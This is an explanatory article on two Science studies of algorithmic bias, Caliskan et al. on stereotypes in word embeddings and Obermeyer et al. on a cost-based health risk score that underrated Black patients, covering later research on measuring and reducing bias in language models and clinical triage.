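# Two Science papers on algorithmic bias: Caliskan et al. (2017) and Obermeyer et al. (2019)

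## What are the two papers, and what questions did they set out to answer?

Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness in a computer program's output, such as ranking equally qualified job applicants differently by race. Two of the best-known studies of it appeared in the journal *Science* two and a half years apart, one on language and the other on health care.

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* on 14 April 2017. They reported that a standard machine-learning method, run on ordinary text from the web, picks up the same associations that psychologists had measured in people, including stereotypes about race and gender. According to the University of Bath, Caliskan was a postdoctoral researcher and Narayanan an assistant professor of computer science at Princeton, while Bryson led a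 research group on transparent AI at Bath.

On 25 October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that a widely used commercial algorithm gave Black patients the same risk scores as much healthier White patients, because it predicted the cost of care instead of illness. The team came from medicine and economics. Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, introduces his co-authors in his *New York Times* column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019): Ziad Obermeyer, a professor of health policy at Berkeley; Brian Powers, a clinical fellow at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston; and Christine Vogeli, a professor of medicine at Harvard.

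*Science* published a short commentary, called a Perspective, alongside each paper. Anthony Greenwald, the psychologist who led the team that introduced the Implicit Association Test in 1998, wrote the one on Caliskan et al., which had adapted that test for machines. Ruha Benjamin, of Princeton's Department of African American Studies, wrote the one on Obermeyer et al.

### The terms

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program computes it from the other words that appear nearby in a large body of text. In *FAQ for our semantics paper*, Bryson (2017) gives the example that "I need to go home and feed my" can be followed by *cat* or *dog*, but not *justice*. Because *cat* and *dog* appear near similar words, their vectors are similar.

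Each vector is like an arrow in a space of about 300 dimensions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is high for *cat* and *dog* and low for *cat* and *justice*. The arrows also preserve some relations between words. *Madrid* is to *Spain* roughly as *Paris* is to *France*, an example that *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) takes from earlier work. Language Log's *The new AI is so lifelike it's prejudiced!* traces the basic idea to the 1960s, when Gerard Salton represented whole documents as vectors of word counts and compared them in much the same way.

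The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort words into paired groups. People are quick to group flower names with pleasant words like *love* and insect names with unpleasant words like *filth*, but slower when the pairings are swapped. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely a person links the ideas. Bryson (2017), in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True*, warns against reading the result as "people find flowers more pleasant than insects". The test compares one complete set of pairings with the opposite set, so it can't show how strongly people link any single pair.

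The health study needs different terms. Suppose a school has a few tutoring places and wants to give them to the pupils who need help most. It might use a program to rank pupils by how much trouble they are likely to have next year. The number used to rank them is a risk score. The program learns from the records of past pupils, and the outcome it learns to predict is the label. Need is hard to measure, so the label has to be a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for it. Exam marks might be a tolerable proxy. If the school instead used the amount each family spends on private tutors, the score would rank poor children too low, because their families can afford less tutoring. The score would still look sensible, since struggling pupils do have more tutors. The hospital algorithm had the same flaw because it used medical spending as a proxy for illness.

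The two papers use the word "bias" differently. In machine learning, it can mean prior information, or what a system expects before it looks at a particular case. Such a bias can be useful, as when a person who hears buzzing in a flower bed expects a bee. Caliskan and colleagues call a bias "stereotyped" when it comes from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and they reserve "prejudiced" for actions based on it. Expecting a nurse to be a woman is a stereotyped bias, and turning down a man for a nursing job because of that expectation is prejudiced.

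People can also hold an association that isn't true. When someone told Bryson that the team had "just proved prejudices are true", she answered that people link good with the right hand and bad with the left, though almost nobody in Europe has believed for centuries that the left side is bad.

Obermeyer and colleagues call a score biased when people in one group are sicker than people in another group with the same score. This can happen even if the system contains no stereotypes.

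Caliskan and her co-authors first made a stronger claim than the one they published in *Science*, which was that language corpora "necessarily" pass on human biases. It appeared in the title of a preprint, a draft made public before peer review, that they posted in August 2016: *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016). Narayanan went further in *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines trained on language corpora*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). "At a high level, bias is meaning", he wrote, so any attempt to remove the bias from word vectors must damage their meaning too.

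The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected in the comments that he could not tell what "meaning" meant. If it covers every association a word has, the claim is true by definition and no experiment could support it. Bryson replied, conceding that it might be "going too far to say that all bias is meaning". Daumé had a good point, and in any case, successful tests on web text could not have shown that bias is unavoidable.

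The published title dropped "necessarily" and changed "human biases" to "human-like biases". In the text, Caliskan and colleagues wrote only that their results "raise the possibility" that the statistics of language reflect all implicit human biases, and asked for further research. In April 2017, Bryson added a note to her post on the preprint (Bryson, 2016). She called the *Science* version far more accurate, credited the journal's reviewers and editors, and admitted that parts of the earlier draft now left the authors "slightly mortified".

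### The dispute over fairness before the papers

Much of the public argument about biased algorithms started with their use in the criminal courts. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a product that scores defendants on their risk of committing another crime. The scores were based on 137 questions, which did not include the defendant's race. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

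Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected ProPublica's analysis. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal on the federal courts' website, blamed faulty statistics and concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in the tool. Other researchers observed that people with the same COMPAS score reoffended at about the same rate in both groups.

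These findings are compatible, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), proved why. (This is the same Mullainathan.) They wrote down three conditions that a fair score might meet:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.6, about 60% go on to reoffend.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
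- **Balance for the negative class.** People who will not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups reoffend at the same rate. Let μ be the share of a group that will reoffend, x the average score of those who will, and y the average score of those who will not. Calibration means the group's average score equals μ, so μ = μx + (1 − μ)y, which rearranges to μ(1 − x) = (1 − μ)y. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), a given x and y fit only one value of μ, so both groups must have the same μ.

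Suppose half of one group and a fifth of another will reoffend, and those who will reoffend have an average risk score of 0.7 in both groups. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, those who will not reoffend must average 0.30 in the first group and 0.075 in the second. Among people who will not reoffend, the average score is therefore four times as high in the first group as in the second.

ProPublica had measured failures of balance, and the tool's defenders had pointed to calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only in situations close to one of the two special cases. The theorem applies to scores from human judges as well as from software. Because it means that almost any score fails some reasonable test, a critic who calls a risk score biased has to name the condition it fails and explain why that condition is the one that matters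 for the use in question.

The causes of bias were also hard to identify, because most researchers had to study commercial systems from outside. ProPublica had scores and outcomes but no formula; Northpointe disclosed a few of the factors and kept the calculations as a trade secret. Obermeyer and colleagues list some findings from this kind of research: advertisements for highly paid jobs reached fewer women, searches for Black-sounding names brought up more advertisements for arrest records, and face recognition did worse on women and Black people. Such studies can show that a disparity exists but seldom where it comes from, which anyone trying to repair the system needs to know. Meanwhile, public concern had grown. In his March 2019 lecture *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan judged that bias had become a bigger issue than privacy in the popular conversation about algorithms.

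### What each team added

The question behind the 2017 paper, as Bryson puts it, was whether word use alone can pass on implicit associations, including prejudices. To answer it, the team took published psychological experiments and their word lists, and ran a counterpart of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) on GloVe, a public set of word vectors built by other researchers. This version measured closeness between vectors instead of reaction time. The team had little room to steer the result because it had not picked most of the words or trained the vectors. Using GloVe also meant that the findings applied to a component developers were already putting into products.

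Other researchers were working on similar ideas. In their preprint, Caliskan and colleagues claimed to demonstrate their result "for the first time", but in the published article they acknowledge that corpus linguists had long known that text carries cultural stereotypes. They also cite concurrent work by Tolga Bolukbasi and others on removing gender bias from word vectors. Bryson lists two more closely related works, a 2012 conference paper that modelled the IAT with counts of short word sequences and an article in the journal *Cognition* that went online a few days before theirs. The *Science* paper stood out for its range, applying a single method to topics from flowers and insects to race, gender, age and illness.

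Obermeyer and his co-authors asked whether a risk score meant the same thing for Black and White patients and, if not, why. The score helped determine who entered "high-risk care management", a programme that gives patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, all tools of this type together are applied to some 200 million people in the United States each year.

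Through a large academic hospital, Obermeyer and his colleagues had information that outside researchers usually lack. They had the insurance data that went into the algorithm, the scores it produced, and its objective, the outcome its developers had set it to predict. They also had the patients' later health records. This information let them trace the disparity to its source. They had no contact with the manufacturer until the analysis was complete.

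In her Perspective *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), Benjamin called the study by Obermeyer et al. "one of the first studies" to examine both the inputs and the outputs of such an algorithm. She accepted the finding but objected to the language. Black patients do not "cost less", she wrote, "so much as they are valued less". Obermeyer et al. had attributed lower use of care to "something about the interactions" between Black patients and the health system, which Benjamin identified as structural and interpersonal racism. They had also mentioned Black patients' reduced trust, and she answered that the medical industry had not been trustworthy. She uses the term "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow system of legal segregation, for the larger pattern of automated systems that deepen discrimination while appearing neutral.

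The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Obermeyer and colleagues do list discrimination and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients among the possible causes. Their data measure the gap in spending but not how much each cause contributes to it. Benjamin bases her argument that racism explains the gap on a different kind of evidence, the history of American medicine.

The 2019 paper cites the 2017 one in a single clause of its introduction, as evidence that language-processing algorithms "encode language in gendered ways". The papers are also connected through Mullainathan. In a 2004 study, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, and found that those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Caliskan and colleagues reused the names from that experiment, minus some rare ones, and found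 that the white-sounding names lay closer to pleasant words than the Black-sounding names did. They offered this as further evidence that implicit bias helps to explain the employers' behaviour. The evidence is indirect, because the vectors came from web pages, not from employers.

In his column, Mullainathan compares the résumé experiment with the hospital study. The first took months of faxing applications and waiting for voice mails before there was any data. The second amounted to checking what an algorithm would do with a patient, hundreds of thousands of times. He concludes that discrimination is easier to detect in algorithms than in people. This holds for researchers who have access to the algorithm and its data.

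## How did Caliskan and colleagues find human-like bias in word vectors, and has the test held up?

Caliskan and colleagues used the largest of four ready-made sets of GloVe word vectors. GloVe's developers had built it from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of text crawled from the web, counting words as neighbours if they fell within a ten-word window. The set has a 300-dimensional vector for each of 2.2 million distinct tokens.

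### How the test works

The team's main tool, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), needs four lists of words. Two lists of equal length, X and Y, hold the targets, such as flowers and insects. The other two, A and B, hold the attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it lies to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

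The test statistic is the difference between the two target lists' total scores:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

The effect size, d, compares the gap between the lists with the variation from word to word:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A permutation test then checks how easily chance could produce the gap. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way, and computes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a statistic at least as large as that of the original lists.

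Suppose two flowers score 0.10 and 0.06, and two insects score −0.08 and −0.04. The test statistic is the flowers' total minus the insects' total, or 0.16 − (−0.12) = 0.28. The flowers average 0.08 and the insects −0.06, a gap of 0.14. The population standard deviation of the four scores is 0.0728, so the effect size is 0.14 ÷ 0.0728 = 1.92. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. But four words can be split into a first and a second pair in only six ways, so even though the real split gives the largest statistic, the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is weak evidence. The real test had 25 flowers and 25 insects, which allow about 126 trillion splits.

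The effect size, d, can be large even when the differences in closeness are tiny. If every score in the example were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.92. It also can't exceed 2, because the standard deviation covers both lists together and is therefore always at least half the gap between their averages.

### What the team found

The team changed the psychologists' word lists only slightly. Some African American names were too rare in the web text, so the team dropped them along with an equal number of randomly chosen European American names. This cut each list in the main race test from 50 names to 32.

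All ten tests gave results in the expected direction, with p-values below 0.02. The table gives the effect sizes beside those from the human tests. A positive number means that the first target is associated with the first attribute. The last column shows the results of repeating the analysis with another method, word2vec, using vectors trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News.

| Targets | Attributes | People (IAT) | GloVe | word2vec |
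|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Names from the résumé experiment | Pleasant / unpleasant | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| The same names | Pleasant / unpleasant (shorter lists) | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
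| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical illness | Temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Caliskan and colleagues warn against directly comparing the numbers in the two columns, because the subjects of an IAT are people, while the "subjects" of WEAT are words. The row on careers therefore doesn't show that the web is more than twice as sexist as people. The vectors blend the writing of everyone whose text is in the corpus, so the test can't measure how one writer differs from another. The two columns do agree on the direction of each association.

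Results can depend heavily on the vectors. In the word2vec column, the effect for the main list of racial names fell by more than half, and the effect for old and young names vanished. The team blamed the smaller corpus, in which many of the names are rare. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), which used much larger lists of emotional words, supports the racial result. It also found that European American names had more pleasant associations, but it found no clear difference in sentiment between male and female names.

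A second method, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), checks whether associations in the vectors follow a real-world quantity. Each word gets a score much like the one above, divided by the standard deviation of that word's cosines with all the attribute words. For 50 occupations, the association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in the job who were women in 2015, so the vectors contain some accurate information about an unequal labour market. For names that both sexes use, the correlation with the percentage of people with the name who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84.

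The team also found gender stereotypes in Google Translate. Turkish uses the pronoun *o* for both "he" and "she", but Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The same thing happened with Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian. These examples show that stereotypes can reach users, but not how often they do or whether word vectors are the cause.

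Caliskan and colleagues argued that before explaining prejudice in some other way, researchers should check whether people could have absorbed it by learning their language. The idea that implicit bias reflects patterns in a person's surroundings has since become more prominent, according to Apsel and Jones's *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). WEAT shows that text contains patterns people could learn, but it can't show that they learn them from text. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that WEAT mixes implicit bias with explicit bias, since people also write down prejudices they hold openly.

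### Can the bias be removed?

Bolukbasi and his co-authors had proposed in 2016 to remove gender bias from the vectors themselves. They found a direction that separates words like *he* from words like *she*, and subtracted it from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as *programmer*. As *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* explains, they wanted to remove relations such as "*man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to *homemaker*" while keeping the harmless ones.

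Caliskan and colleagues called their work complementary, but they doubted that every type of bias has an algebraic formula. They preferred to set explicit rules for acceptable behaviour at the point where a system makes decisions. Princeton's announcement of the paper, which appeared as Neuroscience News' *Human Prejudices Sneak Into Artificial Intelligence* (2017), likewise advised against trying to "sanitize or eliminate" biases. The occupation result gives a reason for this caution, because the link between *nurse* and women reflects both a stereotype and a labour statistic, and subtracting the stereotype also removes the statistic.

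In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that the repair was also incomplete. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors, applied Bolukbasi's method, and used a clustering program to sort the words into two groups. The groups still matched the original gender leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the repair. *Nurse* may no longer lie closer to *she* than to *he*, but it still lies near *receptionist* and other words that originally leaned female.

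Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst defended the subtraction method the same year in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proving that under certain conditions it has the same effect as training on unbiased text. Both their result and Gonen and Goldberg's can be right, because the proof concerns a word's relation to the chosen gender pairs, such as *he* and *she*, while Gonen and Goldberg looked at the relations among the supposedly neutral words. Gonen and Goldberg's result is more worrying for developers, because a program trained on the repaired vectors can still pick up gender from a word's neighbours.

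### Does a WEAT score predict anything?

Ethayarajh and his co-authors criticized WEAT more strongly. They proved that it systematically overestimates bias and showed that the choice of attribute words can sway its result. Part of the problem is easy to see when each target list has only one word. The standard deviation is then exactly half the gap between the two scores, so the effect size is always at its limit of 2 or −2 unless the scores are identical. The 2017 paper protected against such extremes by using longer lists and a permutation test. The criticism casts more doubt on the size of the effects it reported than on its finding that the associations exist.

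Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and others raised a more practical objection in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), which is that WEAT scores may not warn of bias in programs that use the vectors. They trained hundreds of models on vectors with differing amounts of bias, either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech. They found no reliable relationship between the vectors' scores and the bias of the resulting models.

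One possible explanation was that WEAT and the application test measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reran the comparison with both tests measuring the same bias. For the racial test, this meant keeping only names that occurred in a Twitter corpus, which left 20 on each side. A relationship then appeared for pronouns but still not for hate speech, so the 2021 result was partly due to how the researchers had paired their tests. A developer who wants to know whether a hate-speech filter is fair still has to test the filter itself.

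### Word associations in chatbots

GloVe gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, but later models compute a different one for each context, so researchers had to adapt the test. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) put the 2017 word lists into bland sentences such as "This is Adam" and compared vectors for whole sentences. Researchers have since moved towards testing large language models (LLMs) with prompts because the models' internal representations are hard to interpret, according to the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025). Many companies also keep those representations private.

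The best-known prompt test comes from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A model is given a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as *Julia* and *Ben*, and has to write one label after each word. The score is the share of words labeled *Julia* that fit the stereotype (such as *wedding*) plus the share of words labeled *Ben* that do (such as *office*), minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias.

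The preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) gives a typical answer from GPT-4. The model labelled seven school subjects *girl*, five of them in the humanities, and seven *boy*, five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another run, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with *white* and all eight unpleasant ones with *black*. Yet it appeared almost unbiased on standard tests. When a question lacked the information needed for an answer, GPT-4 correctly indicated this 98% of the time.

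According to Apsel and Jones, the published paper reports significant bias in the expected direction on 15 of 21 stereotypes, down from 19 in the preprint. Other researchers have found the same split between direct and indirect questions. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the method to seven models in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but on indirect questions most tended to pair negative words with *transgender* and positive ones with *cisgender*.

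These scores need careful interpretation. The model has to assign every word to one of two groups, so even a slight preference produces the maximum score if it tips every choice the same way. The words *black*, *white*, *dark* and *light* also have meanings unrelated to people.

Bai and colleagues therefore added a test of decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It recommended the White candidate for the executive post more often. When the model did an association task and a decision task in a single prompt, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high for each additional point of association bias. The association score predicted decisions better than an embedding-based measure did.

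This is the link that critics of WEAT had found missing, but the evidence for it is limited. Both tasks were in one prompt, so the first answer could have influenced the second. The embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, not from GPT-4, which puts the embedding-based measure at a disadvantage. GPT-4 also made fewer biased decisions when it judged one person at a time instead of choosing between two.

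Caliskan has gone back to models whose workings are open. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) measure how likely a model is to continue a phrase with each attribute word, relative to all the others in the test. They found all ten of the 2017 associations in GPT-2 and in two versions of Mistral-7B. Across 399 words, the measure correlated at 0.73 with the pleasantness ratings that one Mistral version gave in its own text. They say no earlier measure of this type for text-generating models had shown a strong relationship with what the models write. But most of the words had nothing to do with social groups, and rating a word's pleasantness is a very different task from screening a job applicant.

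Many chatbots now write out intermediate steps, known as reasoning, before they answer. Apsel and Jones ran Bai's association test with and without reasoning on the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They tested each model 50 times per stereotype.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Opus 4.1) | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
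| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama (3.3 70B) | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result best isolates the effect of reasoning, because it compares one model with reasoning on and off. The GPT figures come from two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. Llama had no setting for reasoning, so the researchers could only prompt it to think step by step.

To see whether reasoning weakens learned associations in general, Apsel and Jones also tested words without social meaning, such as *cause*, which is neutral in itself but tends to appear near bad things, and *restore*, which tends to appear near good ones. Reasoning made no significant difference for these words. They suggest that it brings in values the models learned in safety training, which cover race and gender but not the word *cause*. They also allow that the models may only have become better at this particular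 test. The scores may not apply to models released since, because results differed so much between model families.

Tests built from human stereotypes also miss any bias that people don't share. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can acquire new biases.

### Testing decisions directly

Another approach changes a person's race in an otherwise identical case, as the résumé experiment did, instead of measuring associations. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) did this in *Disparity Laundering* with 120 real emergency-department cases. Models from five families rated how urgently each patient needed care on a standard five-level scale. Each model ran first as five independent copies and then as a team whose members read one another's answers. The researchers tried four patterns of communication within the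 teams, for a total of 20 combinations of model and pattern.

Working alone, the models changed their rating by at least one level in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons between the Black and White versions of a patient. Most changes gave the Black version more urgent care. For Llama, 99 changes went in that direction and 11 went the other way. The teams also tended to give the Black version more urgent care in all 20 combinations. The average gap was small, at most 0.069 of a level, which is like moving about 7 Black patients in 100 up by one level. These figures are descriptive estimates, but their consistency makes them persuasive. In 60 separate runs, the gap favoured Black patients 57 times and was zero three times.

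Someone who knew only that chatbots link *black* with unpleasant words would probably have predicted the opposite result. An association score may show that a model treats race as informative, but it predicts poorly who will benefit from a particular decision. Wang and colleagues still count the gap as a harm, because urgent care is scarce and the patients' needs were identical.

Neither telling the final step of the process to be fair nor deleting every mention of race from its input moved the gap by more than about 0.02 of a level. By then, race had already shaped the numbers that the team members passed on. Telling each member to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations. In a rerun with two of the models, the researchers collected 1,983 written explanations from cases where the team's decision differed by race, and none of them mentioned race.

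Wang and colleagues favour giving each team member a different racial version of the same patient. When all the members could read one another's answers, this shrank the gap between those who saw a Black patient and those who saw a White one by 67% to 94%. It failed when each member could read only the previous answer. Leaving race out of the case from the start was simpler and worked as well. It necessarily removed the gap, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it works only if nothing else in the record reveals the patient's race.

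## Why did a health algorithm that never saw race underrate Black patients?

Obermeyer and colleagues studied the algorithm at a large academic hospital that used it to fill places in its care management programme. Their main sample came from the hospital's primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. It included 6,079 people who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White without another race or ethnicity. All were insured, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

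Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary care doctors background information and asked whether the programme would help.

### Right about cost, wrong about illness

Since a score can't usually satisfy every definition of fairness, the team chose the one most relevant to how the hospital uses the score, a form of calibration. In symbols, a score R is free of bias between White patients (W) and Black patients (B) if

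E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

Here Y is an outcome and E stands for its average. The equation holds if White and Black patients with the same score have the same average outcome. Whether it holds depends on which outcome is used for Y.

The algorithm showed little racial bias in predicting the next year's medical costs, since Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 and $4,995.

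Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier medical studies, the team calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in death rates and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

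### How the error arises

The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers left out race.

Care for Black patients in the sample cost more on average than care for White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but Black patients were also much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less than for White patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

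Suppose a White patient and a Black patient have the same four chronic conditions. The White patient sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The Black patient sees them less often and costs $10,199. Both patterns appear in last year's claims, so the algorithm can predict both bills correctly without knowing anyone's race. It then ranks the White patient higher, and if the programme's cut-off is $11,000, only the White patient gets in. If each further illness adds about $1,800 to a year's bill, the Black patient needs a fifth condition to reach the White patient's score.

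Predicting costs more accurately would not remove the bias. As Obermeyer and colleagues write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". The algorithm meets a standard of fairness when judged on costs but fails the same standard when judged on health, whereas in the COMPAS dispute two standards conflicted over a single outcome. A developer can avoid the conflict here by predicting health instead of costs.

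The team calls the problem label choice bias. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier conference abstract on the study, distinguishes it from faulty measurement. Even with perfectly accurate spending records, the bias would remain, because spending was the wrong thing to predict. The abstract attributes that choice to the financial incentives of hospitals and insurers, which differ from society's interest in health.

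### Changing the label

To see how much the label matters, the team trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. All three used the same method and left out race. They differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table covers the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. The middle columns show these patients' share of the test group's total spending and illness.

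| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar, which somewhat overstates the similarity. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model account for about a quarter less of the spending and about 40% more of the illness than those selected by the total-cost model. But they account for nearly as much of the avoidable cost, 18.2% against 18.7%. Even a hospital that mainly wants to prevent expensive emergencies would therefore lose little by switching to the chronic-conditions model.

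The team's formal test for label choice bias asks whether two labels produce the same proportion of Black patients in the high-risk group:

P(B | R > t) = P(B | R′ > t)

R and R′ are the scores from the two labels, and t is a cut-off that selects groups of similar size. These models clearly fail the test, but the test can't show which label is right, because that depends on what the programme is for.

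The hospital asked doctors to review patients before enrolment, which gave them a chance to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection within each percentile of the score. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with undoing a small part of the bias. However, they report a p-value of 0.83 for this difference, so it could easily be chance, and administrative rules also affected who enrolled. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

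The researchers took their results to the algorithm's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients from its national data. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. This replication is strong evidence that the problem was not limited to one hospital. The researchers then proposed a label that combined predictions of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. That figure comes from a first experiment and measures excess illness at a given score, not how many more Black patients would have entered a programme.

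### Two figures that people often misread

The study's best-known result is that the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualify would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues write in their abstract that "remedying this disparity" would produce the increase, and readers could easily mistake this for a claim that they retrained the algorithm and got 46.5%.

The number comes from a simulation. The researchers compared White patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it, and swapped them when the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps use the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. They also only replace White patients with Black ones, whereas ranking everyone by illness would also bring in sick White patients whose cost scores were too low. When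 the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top 3%, and 29.2% of a smaller group the size of the actual programme.

Tools of this kind score an estimated 200 million people, but far fewer enter a programme. At the hospital in the study, 1.3% of the sample was enrolled. *Introducing the Team Card*, a paper on governing medical AI, treats the estimate as enrolment when it cites the study as showing racial disparities in the "program enrolment of over 200 million individuals annually". For this particular algorithm, the conference abstract gives a figure of over 70 million people.

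### Need, benefit and missing diagnoses

Ideally, a hospital would estimate how each patient would fare with and without the extra care, and give places to those the programme would help most. Health systems usually assume instead that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, as do Obermeyer and colleagues when they rank patients by illness. But someone with seven advanced illnesses might gain less from a nurse's calls than someone with three that are just getting out of control. The study doesn't measure benefit, so it can't show that the patients its health label selects would gain more.

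Avoidable cost is a better label than total cost even for a programme that aims partly to save money, because care management mainly prevents sudden crises. Studies find that care management doesn't reduce costs overall, and that spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Avoidable cost also selects more Black patients. The researchers accept that predicting cost was a reasonable and common choice for a programme with that aim. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

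Counting diagnoses can understate illness, because a condition appears in the records only if a doctor has found it. Black patients in the sample were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94. If doctors missed more of their illnesses as a result, the true health gap is larger than the study found, and a model trained on diagnoses will still underrate them. The laboratory results partly address this concern, but only for patients who were tested.

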